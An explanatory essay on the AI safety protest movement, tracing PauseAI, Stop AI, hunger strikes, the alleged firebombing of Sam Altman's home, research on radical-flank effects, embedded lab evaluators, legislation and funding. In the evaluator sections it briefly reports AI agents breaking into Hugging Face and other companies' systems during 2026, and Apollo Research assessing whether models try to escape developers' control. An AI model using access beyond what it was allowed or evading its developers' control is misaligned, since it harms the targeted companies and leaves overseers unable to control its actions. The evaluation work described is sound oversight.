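PauseAI, a network of national groups coordinated by an international body, wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems and eventually a binding treaty. In the fundraising post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes reported that the network had organized in more than 15 countries on about $600,000 since 2023. Coefficient Giving alone has spent hundreds of times that amount on work related to advanced AI. PauseAI's largest protest by the time of the post had drawn 300 people in London, and da Rui and Fournes called it the biggest AI safety protest so far.

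PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare. It holds small demonstrations and lobbies Congress. Elmore said on a podcast that the crowds are small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting," according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI but wanted to break the law, for example by blocking entrances. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men started Stop AI, which wants a ban on AGI, not just a pause.

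Stop AI treats much of the AI safety community as another opponent. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer. The group has also criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he too wants to stop AGI. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters has been Émile Torres, who rejects the whole movement that Yudkowsky comes from.

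### Radical demands and radical tactics

A group can have radical demands, radical tactics, both or neither. The table compares the protest groups with MIRI and two hunger strikers, Michaël Trazzi and Elliot Callender.

| Group or person | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | A temporary pause, backed by a treaty | Lawful protests, petitions, meetings with legislators |
| MIRI | Nobody builds superintelligence | Books, talks, meetings with politicians |
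| Trazzi, 2025 | DeepMind halts frontier models if the other major labs agree to | Hunger strike |
| Callender, 2026 | Any one of eight conditions, some mild and some drastic | Hunger strike |
| Stop AI | A ban on AGI | Blocking doors and accepting arrest |

MIRI's demand is about as far-reaching as Stop AI's, but it uses the methods of an ordinary advocacy group. Trazzi, by contrast, risked his health on a hunger strike for a modest demand. By his own account in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Demis Hassabis for a public statement that would have bound DeepMind only if its rivals agreed.

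The activist Bill Moyer argued that a movement needs four roles: citizens who make the concern seem normal, change agents who organize them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue through defiance. PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes put their group among the change agents and say it uses protests to show how many people care. They also think the movement benefits from radicals who widen the range of acceptable opinion, which is a positive radical-flank effect. But they want PauseAI itself to be moderate, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

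### Blockades, hunger strikes and a lockdown in 2025

In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, which lasted 30 days. He took vitamins and electrolytes during the strike. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) covered his strike and the ones it inspired, including Trazzi's week-long strike outside DeepMind's London offices. Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

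Stop AI got more publicity in November, when someone from the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena. The defense wanted Altman to testify at the trial of the protesters who had demonstrated outside OpenAI.

That month, Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. On November 21, callers told police that he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people," and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI had found his home unlocked and empty that morning. It alerted the labs' security teams and published a warning, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, in which it said it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

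PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding, but Transformer reports that PauseAI had organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Stop AI later said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Reichstadter kept protesting, and in December police booked him into jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

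Moderates and radicals still attended the same events. In March 2026 Trazzi organized a march called Stop the AI Race, which gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Elmore and MIRI's Nate Soares gave speeches, and Stop AI took part. The march's main demand was a mild one, that the heads of the labs commit to pausing if everyone else did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

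### The attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning," which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

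Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack the same day. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. Moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had attended no events and had no role in the group. PauseAI also admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages after the attack, as the group usually does when it bans someone, and had stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

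According to Stop AI, he had also joined its online forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after receiving a firm yes.

San Francisco's district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder and other felonies (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in May (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges over the firebomb, which carry a minimum sentence of five years in prison. In June, police were trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

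At a hearing on July 8, the lawyer for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home said the man had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not yet asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). There seems to be no public report of that hearing's outcome or of a verdict in either court, so the allegations remain unproven.

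### Arrests and another hunger strike at Anthropic

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested at least four protesters who were blocking the front doors, including Reichstadter, and planned to release them with a court date. PauseAI held a rally in London two days later.

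On November 23 Callender, who is 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement and to stop developing AI altogether. He also wants it to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, 2026). But he has said he would end the strike if Anthropic met any one of his eight conditions, which include a warning that "AI might kill everyone" (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). December 2 was his tenth day without food (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026).

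### Research on radical flanks

The sociologist Herbert Haines made the classic case for a positive radical-flank effect in 1984. He collected figures on the outside income of seven American civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. White donors gave more to the moderate organizations as other Black organizations became more radical and riots broke out in the cities, and the increase was greatest in the late 1960s. The groups that embraced Black Power lost much of their outside income. Haines concluded that the radicals helped the moderates raise money. But he had no comparison group, and donors might have given more anyway once the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 made the cause respectable.

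Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested for radical-flank effects in 2022 with two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, involving 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate organization and another group in the same movement. Within each experiment, the researchers kept the moderate organization's description the same and separately varied the other group's agenda and tactics. Support for the moderate organization rose when the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, but not when only its agenda was radical.

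The researchers' explanation is that people who have just read about arson find an organization that writes petitions less radical by contrast, so they identify with it more and therefore support it more. The experiments are strong evidence that this can happen, because they assigned people to versions at random. However, they measured the attitudes people reported right after reading, which may not last or lead to donations and votes.

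In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. A survey company questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not clearly change.

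A gain of 2.6 percentage points is small, though it would be worth having for one week of protest. But nearly everyone in Britain had heard about the blockades, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. The annual UN climate conference also took place that month, and people may have warmed to Friends of the Earth because they followed it. Co-author Cathy Rogers works with Social Change Lab, which studies protest and has argued that AI may suit social movements. She accepts that the effect can also be negative, and told Transformer that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished."

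Studies of real violence are less encouraging for radicals. In 2015 Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. On average, armed groups fighting for the same cause at the same time did not improve a campaign's chances. Campaigns with such groups alongside them tended to draw fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants tended to succeed less often. It is uncertain whether the armed groups caused the lower participation, because harsh governments may both provoke armed resistance and frighten people away from marches. The campaigns studied were also very different from a campaign to regulate companies in a democracy.

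In a 2020 paper, Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violence, he used rainfall around the time of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, because rain keeps people indoors. He estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. This method assumes that rain in April did not affect votes in November in any other way.

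Haines and Wasow disagree less than they seem to, because the same radical action can bring moderates money and lose them elections. Both studies included the riots of the late 1960s, but Haines measured donations and Wasow measured votes. Foundations that feared more riots had a reason to support moderate Black leaders, while frightened voters could choose the candidate who promised order.

### When contrast fails

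A radical group can make a moderate one look better by contrast only if people see two groups and can tell which did what. Simpson and his colleagues made this easy by describing both groups side by side. In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments with 3,399 participants. Participants read about extreme protest without a moderate group for comparison. Blocking roads or damaging property lowered their support for the movement, because they thought the protesters were immoral and felt they had little in common with them.

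If the public thinks of a movement as a single group, the moderates share the blame for what its radicals do. Even when people distinguish them from the radicals, moderates can suffer if people stop paying attention to their cause. Wasow found that violent protests moved news coverage and public concern from civil rights to crime and disorder. An unpopular road blockade may still get people to discuss its subject. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Insulate Britain said it had failed, but more moderate groups then made progress on the same issue, according to Rogers.

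### Can the public tell the AI groups apart?

No published poll or experiment seems to have measured how people react to AI protests. Journalists and activists usually cite polls about AI itself instead. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 percent of British people would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62 percent in 2023. That increase can't show what protests achieved, because far more people were also using AI by then.

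Other evidence suggests that many people would confuse the groups. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and have been at the same events. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters called Elmore about a man who had posted on a different organization's server. Goldman carefully explained the differences in Fortune, but the headline called both "anti-AI groups." PauseAI had objected to that label a few months earlier because it opposes only the most powerful systems. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate groups that warn about AI with those that want to destroy technology by force.

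Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were much easier to tell apart than Stop AI and PauseAI are. Friends of the Earth was about fifty years old and had the support of half the country. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI, so news of a Stop AI arrest may be the first they hear of any organized protest against AGI. Elmore expects the confusion to fade as AI becomes a bigger political issue. She may be right, but only if the groups become well known for different things.

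The quarrel between the groups might help the moderates. A public split gives journalists a simple way to distinguish them, and Stop AI's attacks on effective altruists make it hard to present the whole field as one conspiracy. But Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy who opposes building a mass movement, fears that a popular campaign could lead people to associate reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters." No one has run a test like Simpson's on either view, though it would be inexpensive to do with AI groups.

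### Shared people and separate money

Stop AI began as a radical splinter group founded by people from PauseAI. The two groups no longer share leaders, though some people speak at both groups' events. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which condemned the attack on Altman's home within hours and said that violence and intimidation "of any kind" have no place in the debate (Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026)). The institute also funds the publisher of Transformer, the source of much of the detailed reporting on these groups. There is no public evidence that the institute or the big effective altruist donors fund Stop AI.

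If Haines's mechanism were at work, frightened donors would be giving more to moderates. There is little sign of that in PauseAI's finances. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that its money would run out in October 2026. Its British branch had funding only until the middle of the year. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether the branch had a month to raise £25,000. The research nonprofits have far more money, but they were already receiving large grants in 2017, years before protesters began blocking doors.

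### Did moderates gain access or laws?

AI safety advocates had some of their clearest successes before Stop AI began blocking doors in 2025. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up its AI institute that year, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Transformer credits people who worked inside government and regulatory bodies with much of this. PauseAI existed by then, but it was small and lawful. Policy did not obviously improve after the blockades began. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. These setbacks had obvious political and commercial causes, and Stop AI didn't cause them, but the timing gives no sign that radicals were helping moderates win laws.

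It is harder to judge whether protests have helped activists gain access to politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, but their recent bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the meeting at least as well as protests do. ControlAI, an advocacy group that holds no demonstrations, has persuaded British legislators to sign a statement on extinction risk. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. They take this as a reason to build a bigger movement. Her request also suggests that the existing protests had not yet put much pressure on her colleagues.

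The closest thing to a concession was Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced eleven days after the arrests and on the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike. However, he had already argued for slowing down in September, before either protest, and the delay fell far short of stopping work on self-improvement. The protests may have affected the timing or made the announcement more attractive to the company. Former employees, rival labs, regulators and new shareholders were also pressing Anthropic in those weeks, so nobody could isolate the protests' effect without evidence from inside the company.

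The small scale of the protests is another reason to doubt a large effect of either kind. For now, the organized radical flank consists of a few people whom most voters have never seen. AI protesters have blocked the entrance of an office building for a few hours, while Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on one of Europe's busiest roads. Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates believe the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

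### Violence by individuals and the Zizians

An organized flank has leaders, demands and some control over its members. Officials may prefer to deal with moderates if they think a deal will end the disruption, but moderates can't offer that when an attacker acts alone. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote a manifesto, but no moderate could have promised that he would stop if Congress passed a law. He belonged to neither group, and both reject violence. Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

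The Zizians are even further from being a radical flank of AI safety. They are a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, whose associates met through the rationalist community and then fell out with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. Authorities have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Its members held strong views about AI, animals and decision theory, but the killings were not part of a campaign to change AI policy, and the victims had no influence over that policy.

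Moderates can still suffer from such violence. Most of the riots Wasow studied had no organization behind them, yet white voters apparently reacted anyway. People judge by association, and news reports mention that a suspect posted on a safety group's server or once attended rationalist events. After the firebombing, some figures in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026), and those critics included people who had spent years writing policy papers.

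Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, makes a more serious version of that accusation. She told Goldman that constant predictions of extinction can radicalize young, anxious people even if nobody tells them to be violent. PauseAI counters that desperate people are more dangerous alone than in a peaceful movement that gives them something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said much the same.

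The two cases give each side some support. Moreno-Gama found both groups, and neither gave him an alternative he wanted. But Kirchner's colleagues knew him well enough to see that he had changed, and they warned the labs and the authorities. Someone who read the same predictions in isolation would have had nobody to give that warning. Transformer adds that climate activists have described catastrophe for decades without producing a comparable threat to oil executives, although they rarely predict that everyone will die within a few years.

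Public reaction to the firebombing was mixed. Transformer quotes people on Instagram and Reddit who joked about it or offered to pay the suspect's bail, much as others had celebrated the killing of an American health insurance executive in 2024. These people chose to comment, so their posts don't show what most Americans thought. But the posts suggest that some people saw the firebombing as an attack on a billionaire, while safety advocates saw it as damaging to their own credibility.

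Some moderates had begun protecting themselves well before the attack. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a podcast host, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

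## How safety advocates divide their efforts in 2026

Few of the people who worry about superintelligence join protests. Many more take jobs in labs and government institutes, and others work on legislation and elections. Since 2023, some of the oldest safety organizations have also begun to campaign in public. Advocates disagree about whether public campaigning helps or undermines the other work.

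### Evaluators inside the labs

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would need to see training and internal use as employees do to catch similar incidents.

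Amodei promised them that kind of access in September, and Altman soon did the same. In October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

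Between August 12 and October 29, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it publicly disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed.

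But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. On December 4 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, saying the omitted information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

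If nobody can check the evidence, METR's independence matters more. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The more serious objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. In Selznick's terms, METR shares the responsibility and has the power to publish, but has no say in what Anthropic does.

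OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
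| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not to redact findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this right to explain the limits of its work is essential.

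Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but notes that the assessors lack the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does specify what its staff will review in their six weeks. Before signing, Apollo had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if labs gave evaluators too little access or ignored their findings. No lab is yet publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model because an embedded evaluator objected.

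### Lab staff and government testers

Unlike outsiders, safety employees can change a model while it is still in training, but they can also lose their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them said the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side of a dispute, but employees thinking of warning their managers will have noticed the firings.

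People who work in government institutes don't depend on a lab for their pay, but they often depend on labs for access to models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On December 3 a British minister told Parliament, in answer to a question about Anthropic, that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be accurate, because a lab that normally cooperates can still withhold a particular model. In the United States, a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

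### State laws and federal bills

Safety groups had their first big fight in a legislature in 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

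Congress has been slower. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The proposals have since become tougher. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. By December Representative Lori Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force.

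Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

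The SAFE AI Act would fix the main weakness of METR's position, because companies could not turn away a government evaluator. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, it has one Republican backer, and none of the three proposals is law. Two years of legislative work have produced some disclosure rules in large states and a debate in Washington over much more ambitious ones.

A lab that supports regulation can also try to weaken it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Many safety advocates also criticized the bill. One argument for working with Anthropic has been that a leading lab can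 press for strong rules in Washington, and the draft counts against that argument.

### Election money

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the spring of 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. Its best-known opponent is Public First. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, set up Public First to support candidates who want stronger AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm.

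A large part of the money supporting regulation came from a company the new rules would cover. Public First needed the money because safety donors had little experience with elections and their opponents had started earlier. But the gift also let critics describe the contest as one lab against another.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Ads against him attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities, not his AI bill, so his race was a poor test of voters' views on AI regulation. The spending could still serve as a warning to other legislators, who can see who gets attacked and why.

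### Open letters and MIRI's turn to the public

Advocates' public demands have become much stronger since 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause. In May the heads of the three frontier labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which committed them to no specific action. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the frontier labs did not.

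None of the letters stopped a training run, but they made it easier to express the fear in public, especially for scientists, who could see that respected colleagues had signed. The range of people who signed in 2025 also shows that opposition to superintelligence had spread beyond LessWrong readers.

In 2020 MIRI acknowledged that its main line of research had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international shutdown of large training runs in an article in Time, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment before someone built superintelligence. MIRI had spent most of its history trying to attract a few exceptional researchers, and now it needed to persuade people who did not read technical papers.

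Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It argues that developers train modern AI without designing its goals, so a superintelligence would probably want things its makers never intended and would have no reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The book became a bestseller. Senator Bernie Sanders met both men in February 2026 and has since warned publicly about existential risk. No American legislation so far comes close to their proposed treaty.

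The political advocacy group Humans First starts with voters' existing worries. Alex McCoy, who leads its work with the left, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will draw crowds. He regards these issues as symptoms of one problem, which is that a small group of investors and executives answers to nobody. Warnings about extinction would then be one part of a broader complaint about power.

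### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Two weeks before MIRI's book came out, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such efforts would probably do more harm than good. A movement needs simple demands that last for years, he wrote, but useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does. For example, a campaign for a pause at GPT-4's level would already have been unworkable by 2025. People would also join out of worry about jobs or dislike of technology companies, and those concerns could easily displace the concern about extinction.

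Leicht also argued that politicians take public concern seriously when they believe it is spontaneous, so spending money to build a movement could make real concern look bought. He added that because most people know little about AI safety, they would judge its experts by its most visible protesters. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency on a specific issue, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on child safety laws.

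In reply, PauseAI's da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert explaining the risk to a member of the European Parliament. She is convinced but does nothing, because none of her voters have mentioned it and the industry is lobbying hard. They argue that a better briefing would not change this, but thousands of letters from constituents might, even clumsy ones, because they would show her that people cared enough to write. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

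McCoy told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab wrote that a movement needs shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a good story, resources and a political opening. It thought AI safety was short of most of these.

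The two sides' main claims can be compared with what has happened so far.

**Would a broad movement forget about extinction?** Leicht has a point that demands go out of date. The 2023 pause letter set its threshold at GPT-4, which cheap models now easily surpass. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a pause is only a means, and that they would support a better one if it appeared. But they also think a movement needs one clear demand, so changing it would hurt the movement. There is some evidence against Leicht's fear that other causes will take over. In September 2026 safety groups joined consumer and good-government organizations in pressing the Senate for binding standards on advanced AI. They put catastrophic risk first in their requests and listed child safety among the additional measures. These were professional organizations, though, and a crowd would be harder to keep focused on that risk.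 In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

**Would a mass movement make public concern look bought?** Leicht cites the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Senators rejected the ban partly because Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had shown that many conservative voters opposed it. Leicht thinks this worked because the opposition was plainly genuine, and he notes that PauseAI's part was too small to make it look otherwise. But opponents accuse safety advocates of buying support even without a mass movement. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate about AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money." If opponents make this accusation anyway, avoiding a mass movement protects advocates' credibility less than Leicht hopes.

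Radicals risked discrediting the moderate experts, and the attack on Altman's house in April 2026 was about as bad an association as the moderates could have feared. Eight months later Congress had its strongest AI bills yet, so the attack evidently did not stop legislators from listening to them. It may still have hurt the moderates, but the harm would be hard to see because the summer's AI incidents gave legislators a separate and powerful reason to act.

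The fate of SB 1047 supports the activists' view that experts lose without a constituency, since prominent scientists backed the bill, the industry fought it and the governor vetoed it. But SB 53 became law a year later without a mass movement, though its supporters had to give up the audits and the shutdown requirement. In the Senate vote, the industry lost badly to people who already had followers, most of whom came from outside AI safety.

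These cases suggest that allying with groups that already have members works better than building a new movement. McCoy and Leicht disagree less on this than their rhetoric suggests, because a union or a parents' group is both a real constituency and a narrow one. The events of summer 2026 only partly fit Social Change Lab's theory. AI agents broke into other companies' systems, which is the kind of trigger the theory describes, but the break-ins seem to have influenced legislators much more than they drew crowds, since the November protest at Anthropic was still small.

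Da Rui and Fournes could reply that crowds grow only where somebody has organized in advance, and that PauseAI has had very little money for organizing. They may be right, in which case nobody has really tested a mass movement for AI safety yet.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to show that it now advises many donors, not only Moskovitz and Tuna. It remains the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but its exact share is uncertain because nobody publishes a reliable total for spending in the field. It looks dominant to a small nonprofit seeking a grant, but much less so if government institutes and the labs' own safety teams are counted.

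Lab money is growing faster. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is a combined total of at least $400 million a year, more than three times Coefficient's recent annual funding for all its work on advanced AI. PauseAI's total spending since 2023 equals about half a day of that investment. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture has fewer personal ties to Anthropic than METR does, but it has more commercial reasons to stay on good terms because it also earns money by helping businesses use AI.

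The fortunes of Anthropic's founders could be larger still. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The pledges are not limited to AI safety, and some of the money will probably go to global health and other causes.

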